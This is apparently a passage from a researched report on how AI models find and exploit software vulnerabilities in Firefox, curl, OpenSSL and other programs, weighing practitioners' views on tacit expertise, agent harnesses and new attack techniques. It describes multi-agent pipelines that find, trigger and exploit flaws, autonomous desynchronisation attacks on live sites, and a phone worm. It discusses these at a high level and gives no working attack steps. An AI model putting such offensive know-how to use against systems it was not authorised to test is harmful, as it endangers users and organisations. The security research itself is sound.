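Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 to search the Firefox browser for vulnerabilities. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that they scanned nearly 6,000 files and submitted 112 reports. They found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. That is about one vulnerability for every 270 files, so an expert who could open only 30 files would have to choose them far better than chance to expect to find one.

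Carlini thought that this search had found most of what Opus 4.6 could find. Weeks later, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities identified by Claude Mythos Preview. Some of the increase may be due to Mozilla's own harness, or to parts of the browser that the first search hadn't covered. But it suggests that although an exhaustive search removes the need for skill in choosing files, it doesn't help much if the model can't recognize the flaws in them.

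Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla assigns the high rating from the symptoms of a crash, without building an exploit, so a high rating does not mean that a working attack exists. An attacker would usually need to combine several flaws to take over the browser. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

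Mozilla's engineers still chose where the agents looked, using human judgment and automated signals to direct them to particular files and functions. In the core instruction, they told the agent that this part of the code contained a bug and asked for a test that would trigger it. Like a CTF player, the agent started with a reason to keep looking for a bug, although here there might not be one. Requiring a working test made it harder for the agent to satisfy the request with an invented bug.

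The autumn results are harder to interpret. Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026) reports that Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 flaws. Mozilla credited 41 to OpenAI, 102 to its own staff and 24 to independent researchers. Models probably found some of the flaws credited to staff, since Braun and Kerschbaumer write in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2026) that Mozilla still uses them to look for bugs. Mozilla also now publishes a separate notice for each memory flaw its staff find, whereas it used to group many under one number. Comparing the 167 with counts from earlier releases would therefore be misleading, and Braun and Kerschbaumer warn against treating such counts as a measure of security.

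### What changed for curl

The maintainers of a program see the bad reports as well as the good ones. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, had complained publicly about reports written with AI. His slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), include a report that described a nonexistent function and a crash that never happened. The project stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026. Reports kept coming, but now they were mostly good. By October, he was objecting to calling them slop, in *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), because they were typically accurate, though much too wordy.

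Mozilla describes a similar change over a few months and credits both better models and better harnesses. Stenberg's testimony deserves particular weight because he had been a critic and false reports took up his team's time. Handling accurate reports also took time. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* reports about ten new submissions a day during one stretch, with 13 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication.

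His remaining complaint is that AI is very good at finding bugs but still weak at understanding the security context. Many reports correctly describe a bug but wrongly call it a vulnerability. To tell the difference, a tester needs to know how people use the program and what an attacker could gain, which may not be apparent from the code.

Several companies have now searched curl for vulnerabilities, and one company's failure to find more has not reliably meant that none remained. AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, reports in a press release (AISLE, 2026) that it submitted 29 findings in August, after other AI systems had reported no further vulnerabilities. It says that 28 were valid and 24 became catalogued vulnerabilities. These included 18 of the 24 vulnerabilities that curl fixed in its October release. Stenberg praises the findings in the same press release.

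Then on 5 November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent the curl project 45 more claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs (Stenberg 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Anthropic rated 44 of the 45 as low severity and one as medium. Curl's maintainers then had to work out which claims were right.

AISLE's results for OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet uses, are more striking. Intel 471, a security company, repeats AISLE's report that its system found all 12 previously unknown flaws disclosed in OpenSSL's January 2026 patch, and 13 of the 14 flaws catalogued in 2025. By these figures, AISLE found more than anyone else who reported flaws in that period, but we can't tell from them what share of OpenSSL's flaws it found or how many experts were looking just as hard. Stenberg also credits a team of skilled humans at AISLE, and the totals don't separate their contribution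 from the software's.

### Old mistakes in new places

Most of these vulnerabilities belong to known bug classes. Of the 167 flaws fixed in Firefox 159, 97 involved using memory after the program had released it, the same mistake as in Heelan's two Linux flaws.

Two examples from Carlini and colleagues show how an agent can find such a flaw. In GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files, the agent tried fuzzing and then reading the code, both without success. It then searched the history of changes, found an earlier security fix, and looked for other places that still needed the same fix. In OpenSC, which handles smart cards, fuzzing and reading the code failed again, so the agent searched for functions that programmers know to be unsafe. An expert could explain either method in a sentence, so neither depends on tacit knowledge. The agent did drop approaches that weren't working, which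 agents often fail to do, but Anthropic chose these examples from several hundred, so they may not be typical.

Other flaws had escaped notice for a long time, although most of them also belong to familiar classes.

| Software | Approximate age of the flaw | What had to happen to trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Linux network file server | 22 years | Two clients had to act in a particular order |
| Firefox, page transformation code | 20 years | One operation had to reorganise a table that another was still using |
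| FFmpeg, video decoder | 20 years | A video had to contain exactly 65,535 frames |
| Firefox, form captions | 15 years | Several rare conditions in distant parts of the browser had to coincide |

AISLE reports a curl flaw that is 25 years old, older than any of these. An old flaw is not necessarily hard to find. Carlini calls the FFmpeg flaw boring and thinks that a person who had read a one-sentence description of it would find it. A fuzzer would be very unlikely to build a video of exactly the right length, and evidently nobody reading the code had asked the right question about the right line. The old flaws are therefore good evidence that human attention had left gaps, as Happe and Cito suspected it would. They are weaker evidence that the model is better at choosing where to look, since an exhaustive search would also cover places experts never thought to check.

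The flaw in CGIF, a library for GIF images, is harder to explain as recognition. The programmers assumed that compression would always make an image smaller. The agent worked out that the compression method occasionally has to insert an extra marker, and that enough of these markers would make the result larger than the original and overflow the memory set aside for it. A test could execute every line of the library without revealing the flaw. It was an ordinary buffer overflow, but the agent had to understand the compression method to find it.

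None of these projects has reported a technique that is clearly new to the field. As of March 2026, Carlini had seen nothing comparable to the moves of the Go program AlphaGo, which no human would have considered. Mozilla likewise saw no bug in its results that an elite human researcher could not have found. In its logs, agents repeatedly tried to break out of the browser's sandbox (the barrier that contains a compromised web page) by a route that outside researchers had reported in earlier years. The attempts failed because Mozilla had since redesigned the browser to close that route. We would expect agents that draw heavily on published methods to try a known route like this.

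The way people run these searches may also filter out new techniques. A checker that accepts only memory errors can't confirm an unfamiliar kind of flaw, and a reviewer with hundreds of reports to read is more likely to reject one they can't follow. Carlini's test was whether he could understand the finished report, and understanding a report is much easier than finding the flaw. The best candidate for an undocumented technique is still the one GPT-5.2 used against QuickJS, which Heelan suspects professionals already know.

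### What the published totals leave out

People who search a program and find nothing have little reason to write about it. The announcement of the 500 flaws omits the number of runs that found nothing, and Carlini did not know the exact success rate of his file-by-file runs when the podcast's hosts asked. Heelan published his misses and false reports, which makes his figure of 8 in 100 more useful than many larger numbers. Another exception is the research organisation Epoch AI, which spent about $100,000 trying and failing to repeat on Chrome an attack that had worked on Firefox, according to a Russian news report, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026).

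Costs are also hard to find. Carlini doesn't pay for his tokens and says he has no incentive to economise. Ben Asher and colleagues report that finding the Firefox flaws cost about a tenth as much as exploiting them, and that they spent about $4,000 on attempts at exploits. They don't report the cost of the whole search. The total must also include the labour of dealing with the results. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and Stenberg says in his slides that each issue takes hours to days of work.

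Those people also supply expertise that is credited to the model when its findings are totalled. Heelan had to recognise one good report among about fifty bad ones. Anthropic's researchers checked flaws before reporting them, and in the Firefox project they needed Mozilla's help to learn which findings were worth reporting.

The companies that report the most vulnerabilities sell the models or services that found them. Mozilla and curl are more reliable sources because they have to deal with every false report, although Mozilla worked closely with Anthropic and had its own reasons to present hundreds of old bugs as good news. Their statements establish that the flaws were real, but not that the models were good at choosing which files to examine, because nobody has asked experts to pick files in advance and compared their choices with where the flaws turned up.

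Carlini's procedure would make part of such a test fairly easy. The model has already rated every file, so he could run the same search on a random sample of the files it discarded, and experts could rate the same files for comparison.

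## What practitioners conclude, and the evidence they cite

No one has yet compared experts' choices with a model's, so practitioners argue mostly from what they have seen at work. As of 2026, nearly all of them accept that models find real flaws, but they disagree about how much of an expert's knowledge the models have and how much of it the work requires. Most sell models, human testing or tools, and their conclusions often favor what they sell.

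### What a model knows before it starts

Thomas Ptacek makes the fullest case for the models in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, an essay he published with Erin Ptacek on 30 March 2026. He spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities professionally and now works for a company that hosts virtual machines, so he has no obvious financial stake in the answer. He predicted that within a few months, a substantial part of high-impact vulnerability research, maybe most of it, would consist of pointing an agent at source code and asking it to find unknown flaws.

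Ptacek starts from what a model has learned before anyone gives it a task. This includes the documented bug classes, the known ways of turning a small memory error into full control, and many connections across public code, such as which parts of the Linux kernel depend on one another. Finding a vulnerability then means matching a bug class to the code and working out whether an attacker can reach and exploit the flaw. He thinks models are very good at this kind of search, especially because an exploit clearly works or doesn't and an agent never gets bored.

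Ptacek's best example is fonts. Exploit developers once studied in detail how font libraries arrange their data in memory, not because fonts interested them but because attackers can feed data to font code, and knowing its memory layout helped them build reliable browser exploits. Few people would put up with learning such things for a less prestigious target, so Ptacek thinks experts' lack of interest partly protected routers, printers and hospital systems, any of which an agent can study.

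If he is right, much of what experts know is tedious to learn but not tacit. For example, anyone could have written down how a font library uses memory, and the library's source code already contains most of that information.

Another of his examples is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attack is now famous and a current model can remember it. About a dozen years ago, researchers found that the web framework Rails would accept data in a format called YAML, that the YAML code would create any object the data described, and that an attacker could use those objects to run code. These details had all existed for a long time before somebody combined them. Ptacek thinks a model trained on the world's web frameworks already understands this and only needs someone to ask. To test his claim, someone would need a model whose training text ends before the discovery, or a similar combination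 that nobody has published.

He also puts the success rate of Carlini's search at almost 100%. That figure can only refer to the reports that passed a second agent's check, because most individual runs found nothing.

Finally, Ptacek argues that models don't need to match the best experts. His only evidence is his own recollection that the most damaging flaws he found in his career tended to be the boring ones, but Jericho makes a similar point about penetration tests in *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition*, a reply from April 2026. Red teams still take over Windows networks with the same old methods, and elaborate memory defences do nothing to protect a database that anyone can query from the internet.

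Ptacek's forecast is unusual because it gives a date, and the hundreds of flaws that models found in Firefox and other programs later that year are consistent with the trend he predicted. It is harder to establish whether agents now do most of the important research, because nobody counts the research that companies and governments keep to themselves. Josh Aas, who writes for a project that promotes memory-safe software, has no bug-finding product to sell. Aas (2026) writes that a model's report to an open-source project was probably worthless in 2025, but by July 2026 he doubted that human researchers would be more effective than models at reducing the vulnerabilities in a program.

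### What feedback added

In *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* (April 2026), Mathias Payer, a professor of computer security, says instead that agents learned exploitation from countless CTF write-ups, research papers and conference talks. He doesn't try to measure how much each contributed.

But most of his explanation concerns feedback. In 2025, people typically asked a chatbot to read a file and report any bugs, and most of the reports were useless. In the newer arrangement, one agent goes through the program and lists suspected flaws. A second runs the program to check whether any input can reach each suspect section, a third tries to trigger the bug, and a fourth tries to turn the resulting crash into an exploit that gets past the defences. Each agent works only on what the previous one has confirmed.

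The chatbots of 2025 were presumably trained on many of the same write-ups and talks, and they should have done better if that had been enough. Payer's history therefore suggests that published techniques became much more useful once agents could try them out, although the models also improved over the same months.

Alisa Esage, who runs a company that does and teaches vulnerability research, anticipated part of this in *Vulnerability Research in the Age of AI* (2024), a keynote at the VXCON conference. She argued that finding vulnerabilities depends mainly on recognising patterns, which language models do well. Exploit development depends on reasoning in a tight loop of trial and feedback towards a fixed goal, and she thought models were worse at this. She expected that anything beyond simple exploits would require another leap in AI.

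The tests on QuickJS and Firefox have since made Esage's view outdated as a description of current models. But she was right that skill at finding flaws would come first, and she identified what was missing. Agents now work in the kind of loop she described. Her conclusion that hacking "is everything that AI is not" has held up less well than these points.

### Technique that nobody has written down

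Ptacek's essay itself includes the objection most relevant to tacit knowledge. He showed his argument to several veterans, including one he calls the smartest vulnerability researcher he knows. This researcher, whom he doesn't name, agreed that agents would produce working exploits for practically everything, but only as variations on well-documented themes. The researcher said that a lot of technique isn't documented at all, and that it remained to be seen whether agents could reproduce it.

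Ptacek mostly concedes the point but questions how much it matters. He agrees that it leaves room for people at the most sophisticated end of the field, but says that most exploit development isn't new science. It takes determination, luck, basic programming and debugging skill, and familiarity with the literature. He adds that deep insight sometimes helps, and so does "who your friends are". That last remark supports the objector, because if friends matter, some useful technique passes between people without appearing in print, much as Collins found among scientists building lasers.

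Jericho agrees with the researcher about the flaws that sell for a million dollars or more and regards the question as open. He describes himself as an AI skeptic, partly because a couple of years earlier he had asked ChatGPT to find simple web flaws in a code repository. Every flaw it reported was imaginary, and some were in files that didn't exist. He also believed that getting results like Carlini's meant spending a lot of time training a system for that one task. But Carlini used a short prompt and the same model that Anthropic's customers had, so on this point Jericho's skepticism relied too much on what older models had needed.

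LWN (2026) quotes a passage, apparently from Mozilla, whose writers say they have seen no category or complexity of vulnerability that humans can find and Mythos Preview can't. This is good evidence about techniques Mozilla knows, but it doesn't answer the objection, which was about techniques Mozilla doesn't know. A browser maker learns about techniques when people report them or when it catches an attack, and someone with a private technique has strong reason not to report it.

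The claim is hard to test because an expert who describes a secret technique to the testers has begun to document it. But several exploit developers could each build a practice target that they believe only an unpublished technique will defeat, and submit a sealed description of that technique. If agents broke the targets, the testers could open the descriptions to check whether the agents had used the same technique or found an easier way in. None of the practitioners in this dispute cites such a test. The closest thing to one is still GPT-5.2's approach to Heelan's hardest challenge.

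Another of Ptacek's friends, who works for a large vendor, thought exploits would remain difficult even after flaws became easy to find, because modern systems have several layers of defence. The friend also expected the best results to come from people who could combine agents with formal methods and program analysis tools. Ptacek replied that, for an agent, each layer is just another instance of the same problem. The results so far don't show which of them is right, since Heelan's agent got past several layers in QuickJS, but the Firefox exploits ran without the rest of the browser's defences.

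### Whether a model can invent a technique

Reproducing an unwritten technique is different from inventing one, and Zayne Zhang, who runs Hacktron, a company that sells AI hacking agents, doubted that agents were ready to invent. In his undated post *AI Hackers*, he writes that original research of the kind that takes years, like James Kettle's, is perhaps "still a bit too much to ask". He thinks this matters little commercially because most vulnerabilities repeat old mistakes, which agents can be good at finding. His doubt has some credibility because he sells this kind of product, at least for the time when he wrote it.

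In 2026, Kettle investigated the question himself in his speciality, HTTP desynchronisation. A request to a website often passes through several servers, and if two of them split the requests at different points, an attacker can interfere with other visitors' requests. *Can AI do novel security research?* describes the HTTP Terminator, an autonomous system Kettle built to invent new ways of causing such mismatches and try them on live websites. He reports that it worked and that the resulting attacks compromised banks, security products and government systems.

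According to Risky Business, a security podcast, the system generates and tests tens of thousands of possible techniques, and some of those that worked had not occurred to Kettle. It uses unexpected results as starting points for further ideas. This method suits a search well even if most of the ideas are bad, because a server's response gives some evidence of which ones deserve another look.

These results go further than the flaws found in Firefox or curl, which needed no new technique, but they still add to a class of attack that Kettle already knew extremely well. Hughes (2026), in *Can AI invent new attack techniques?*, says the system applied Kettle's own research process to an area he had researched for four years. The model supplied ideas that he hadn't had, but he knew which area was worth exploring and how to recognise a promising result. We can't tell from this how well the system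 would do without that guidance, or in a field its builder didn't know. Kettle also presented discoveries that he says are beyond what the system can do autonomously.

Hughes and Kettle both work for PortSwigger, which makes Burp Suite, a popular tool for testing websites. According to Risky Business' *James Kettle built an AI hacker* (2026), a sponsored interview from May, PortSwigger was already planning to build the research into Burp Suite. The company therefore benefits if people believe the system is inventive, but also if they believe it needs an expert and a good tool. PentesterLab (2026), which trains human testers and so has a commercial interest in the question, reads the work as showing that AI is a research partner and not a replacement.

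PentesterLab also notes that giving the model more context could make it less creative, because it stuck too closely to known techniques. EvoHunt's playbooks occasionally had a similar effect. If the effect is general, the expertise that helps an agent find ordinary flaws could hinder it when it needs a new idea.

Michał Zalewski, who wrote American Fuzzy Lop, one of the most widely used fuzzers, was less impressed by the models' originality. On 14 June 2026, two months before Kettle presented his work, he said in Security Cryptography Whatever's *Facing the Vulnpocalypse with lcamtuf* (2026) that everything he had seen so far was models applying known methods on a larger scale and finding familiar kinds of problem. He didn't rule out new results in security, because he acknowledged that models had produced them in fields such as mathematics.

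Ptacek, who co-hosts the podcast, doesn't expect a model to invent a bug class on request either. He expects new classes because many more people will be able to pursue difficult ideas. He recalls projects in which his team wanted to attack a device through its radio signals. They soon found that getting an unfamiliar radio protocol to work took far too long, so they opened the device and connected to its wiring instead. A model that knows electrical engineering might make the radio attack practical for testers who have the idea but lack the time and background to pursue it.

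### Hunches and leads that fall apart

Bugcrowd, whose bug bounties depend on human hackers, gives the firmest denial that AI can learn a hacker's intuition. In a post written in 2025 or later, the company says that AI does not follow a hunch, notice the one response that doesn't fit, or change direction when an early lead fails.

Bugcrowd's evidence is thin. It cites research on "vibe coding", in which people describe a program to an AI instead of writing the code, and an Amazon executive's opinion that developers need to guide the AI well, but neither concerns hacking. It also cites a Berkeley project in which agents searched 188 open-source projects and found 17 vulnerabilities, 15 of them previously unknown. Bugcrowd emphasises that people had to check the impact of those findings, but the result counts slightly against its position.

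The claim is specific enough to test, and as an absolute claim it is now false. AISI saw agents form hypotheses about unfamiliar services and design experiments to check them. PentesterLab (2026) describes another example, in which OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits asked a model called GPT-5.5-Cyber to examine zlib, a compression library that many people had already reviewed. The model decided that rereading the code was unlikely to be productive and built a set of fuzzing tests instead. One test produced a crash, but the model worked out that it required conditions a real program was unlikely to create, and judged that it probably didn't matter in practice.

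This resembles the researcher who stops investigating a crash in a photo viewer because it looks harmless, except that the model had worked out a reason. OpenAI has an interest in publicising such a case, and one good decision is little evidence of how often the model makes bad ones. Experts may well change direction more reliably than agents, which is a weaker version of Bugcrowd's claim, but nobody has measured how reliably experts do it.

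Other practitioners think the human advantage comes earlier in the process, in deciding what to attack. A researcher at Snyk Labs, part of a company that sells security tools, calls the choice of topic and approach human researchers' biggest advantage. In September 2026, the security firm Calif demonstrated a worm that spreads between phones through WeChat calls, even if nobody answers. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, Calif says its team, working with AI, found the bug and wrote the first exploit in about two days, then took another week to build the worm. Calif credits AI with most of the work and its own staff with the judgment about what to target and how to test safely.

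One answer, from Ptacek's essay, is that successful exploit developers will stop choosing targets and aim at everything. That could replace the skill of guessing which program has a weak spot. It would not replace the decision that a flaw in WeChat calls is worth a week's work, which depends on how people use their phones and what they would lose. It also would not help with testing a worm safely, where a mistake could affect people outside the experiment.

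### Networks that never reached the training data

In a 2026 interview with Big Technology, Snehal Antani says that models have trained on open-source material, CTFs and practice machines, but on hardly any data from networks in real use. He thinks this is why they do well in laboratories and badly on actively defended networks. He also says they commit to one path too early. His company, Horizon3, sells decoys and automated attacks, and he calls the latter an AI cyber weapon, so he isn't arguing that AI can't hack.

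The premise is plausible, since companies rarely publish records of their own networks, but outsiders can't check it because AI companies don't disclose everything they train on. The conclusion is less certain. Company networks may be similar enough for public material to cover much of what matters, as Happe and Cito suggest, and an agent can learn much about a network by exploring it. Antani's main evidence is his company's decoy experiment, which did not involve a live network. Even if models behave the same way on a live network, a lack of production data is only one possible reason, since training that never penalised them for setting off an alarm would have much the same effect.

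AISI's hardened network was a partial test of his claim, and two OpenAI models passed it. But no security team was defending the network, so it is still unclear how models cope with defenders who respond to their attacks. It would be fairly easy to find out, at least for one network and one team, by having the same defenders face agents and human red teams without knowing which was which.

Antani concedes that models help with one task, comparing a patched program with the previous version to attack customers who haven't installed the patch. This used to take rare skill, and he says models have cut the time to a fraction. Willison reports a supporting case. Anil Madhavapeddy, a maintainer of the OCaml programming language, saw someone probing a website for a flaw about ten minutes after developers shared the patch for discussion, and concluded that automated systems were watching the code.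 Expertise in comparing versions never depended on secret knowledge, because all the information is in the two files.

### In the model or in the code around it

Practitioners who agree that an agent is skilled can still disagree about whether the skill comes from the model or from the code around it. In January 2026, on the discussion site Hacker News, a user called cookiengineer argued that language models could repeat and translate known exploits but not discover new ones. Ptacek replied that a penetration testing agent doesn't draw all its knowledge from the model. The point of such an agent, he said, is that its human-written code also contains a lot of knowledge about how attacks work. cookiengineer thought this conceded the point, because if people had encoded the knowledge, the model shouldn't get the credit.

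Two months later, Ptacek stressed how little code Carlini had needed. He said in his essay that anyone could write the scripts in 15 minutes, and he admitted that he had expected a security agent to need code indexers, fuzzers and other specialised tools. His two positions differ partly because in January he was discussing tests of running systems, where the tester can't simply go through a list of source files. But he had also changed his mind about how much help a model needs. He said he would be happy to learn that he had gone too far, because he finds the tools the exciting part of the work.

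Carlini has a reason to distrust elaborate harnesses. In the March interview with Security Cryptography Whatever, he described one he had written in late 2024 for attacks on machine learning systems. The models of the time could do nothing sensible unless he limited them to editing six files and running three commands. Newer models in the same harness tried to start jobs in the background and read code while they waited, but the harness hindered this. He also recalled a science-related benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 40% in the benchmark's original harness and 92% in Anthropic's general-purpose one.

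For similar reasons, Ptacek said he was pessimistic about start-ups that sell bug-hunting agents. Carlini, whose employer sells the model, viewed them more favorably. He compared them to programmers who once took great pains to write games in machine code to get the most out of the current processor. They had a game to sell until the next processor made that effort unnecessary.

Hadrian, a Dutch company that sells automated penetration testing, argues that the harness matters. Techzine describes Hadrian's free tool, OpenHack, which maps the places where an attacker could get in, assigns each to an agent set up as a specialist, and passes every finding through review and a separate triage agent. Hadrian says it found hundreds of issues in open-source applications within hours using ordinary models. But the company did not also run the same models without the workflow, or a stronger model on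 the same applications, so nobody can tell how much of the result came from Hadrian's expertise.

Hacktron tries to copy how experts think. In *How to Make AI Hack like a Human*, Pedhapati says he needs to understand how he and other top hackers think before he can begin to transfer that process to a hacking agent. He believes the best hackers stand out by reasoning about flaws that emerge from interactions between systems. He also believes practice alone doesn't always produce this ability, because he has seen near-beginners rapidly overtake others. OpenAI has hired Hacktron to look for vulnerabilities in its systems, which suggests that at least one model company sees value in the approach.

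Hacktron's approach has the same weakness as the interview studies, because an agent built from experts' accounts would reproduce any mistaken beliefs the experts have about how they work. Thacker corrected his agent wherever it behaved unlike a hacker, which avoids some of this problem because an expert can often see that a move is wrong without being able to explain the right one.

A small experiment reported by PentesterLab bears on this dispute. Eddie Zhang tested several tools on a flaw in phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses, before it was published. A conventional scanner missed the flaw, as did an autonomous hacking agent that ran for almost 12 hours and used 60 million tokens. The most advanced models found it on only some attempts. A smaller model running on Zhang's own hardware found it every time, because a simple harness made it go through the program file by file.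 Almost every model recognised the flaw once it reached the right file.

So the harness made the difference, but it contained almost no expertise and only made sure the model looked everywhere. Running the model locally made a review of 120 million tokens affordable. The biggest improvement to Thacker's agent was similarly mundane. At one point it was using 80% of its tokens trying to log in to websites, and he solved this by setting aside a physical computer to keep it logged in.

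When people in the security industry credit the harness, they may mean thorough coverage, routine support such as handling logins, or an expert's method. Only the expert's method would be tacit knowledge that someone had managed to pass on. One could test what it adds by giving the same model the same budget twice, once with a plain loop over the files and once with the expert's workflow. On current evidence, the plain loop is hard to beat where source code is available, but Ptacek's January view may still be right about live systems.

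### What becomes of the craft

Zalewski told the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever that he found it depressing, on some level, that a computer could now do what he had always enjoyed as well as he could or better, and for much less money. But he also thinks the industry has always overrated vulnerability research because it makes security people look clever. In his view, most companies that suffer a break-in have failed to install a patch, lost track of their equipment or employed someone who fell for a trick, so having five times as many unknown flaws, or half as many, would make little difference. He has also written a book about electronics because he wanted to leave something more durable than his security books, which are now obsolete.

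Ptacek thinks the people who do the most advanced research are no more gifted than other engineers. He thinks they had the chance to learn the field, and that agents will now give many others the same chance. This is almost the opposite of Pedhapati's belief in talent. One could investigate the disagreement by giving capable programmers with no security background the same agents as experienced researchers and comparing what the two groups find.

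*AI and the Artisan Vulnerability Researcher*, published by the security company Root Evidence after Mythos Preview was announced, predicts that finding vulnerabilities will become a craft again. Its author entered the field around 2000, when a small group found almost every web flaw by hand. Their techniques then spread through courses, talks and free tools until scanners could apply them. The author expects AI to finish this process, perhaps over a decade or more, by removing the easy flaws and leaving rare, poorly understood ones that will again take curiosity and tedious persistence to find.

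AISLE's *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* describes the company's goal of turning an "artisanal hacker craft" into a repeatable industrial process, which it sells.

The argument for the artisan depends on the assumption that finding whatever AI misses will require a human, but the next model may find some of what this year's models miss. The author doubts that AI will reliably discover entirely new attack techniques before people do, though Kettle's results weaken the grounds for that doubt. Esage started from a similar prediction in 2024 but reached a gloomier conclusion. She expected that as models both write code and look for bugs in it, the remaining vulnerabilities would become so deep and subtle that people could not always follow them.

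In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin estimates that Mythos Preview and earlier methods together found 70–80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the programs they examined, so no later model will find as many old ones. This is a guess, but researchers can test it by running later models on the same programs. AISLE's late discoveries in curl are a reason to treat the estimate with caution.

None of these forecasts explains how people would become artisans. Today's experts built their intuition largely through practice, and most of the flaws they learned from were probably not especially hard to find. If agents find such flaws first, beginners will have fewer chances to find real ones. They could still practise on old software and CTFs, as many of today's experts did, but they would need to practise longer before anyone had a reason to pay them.
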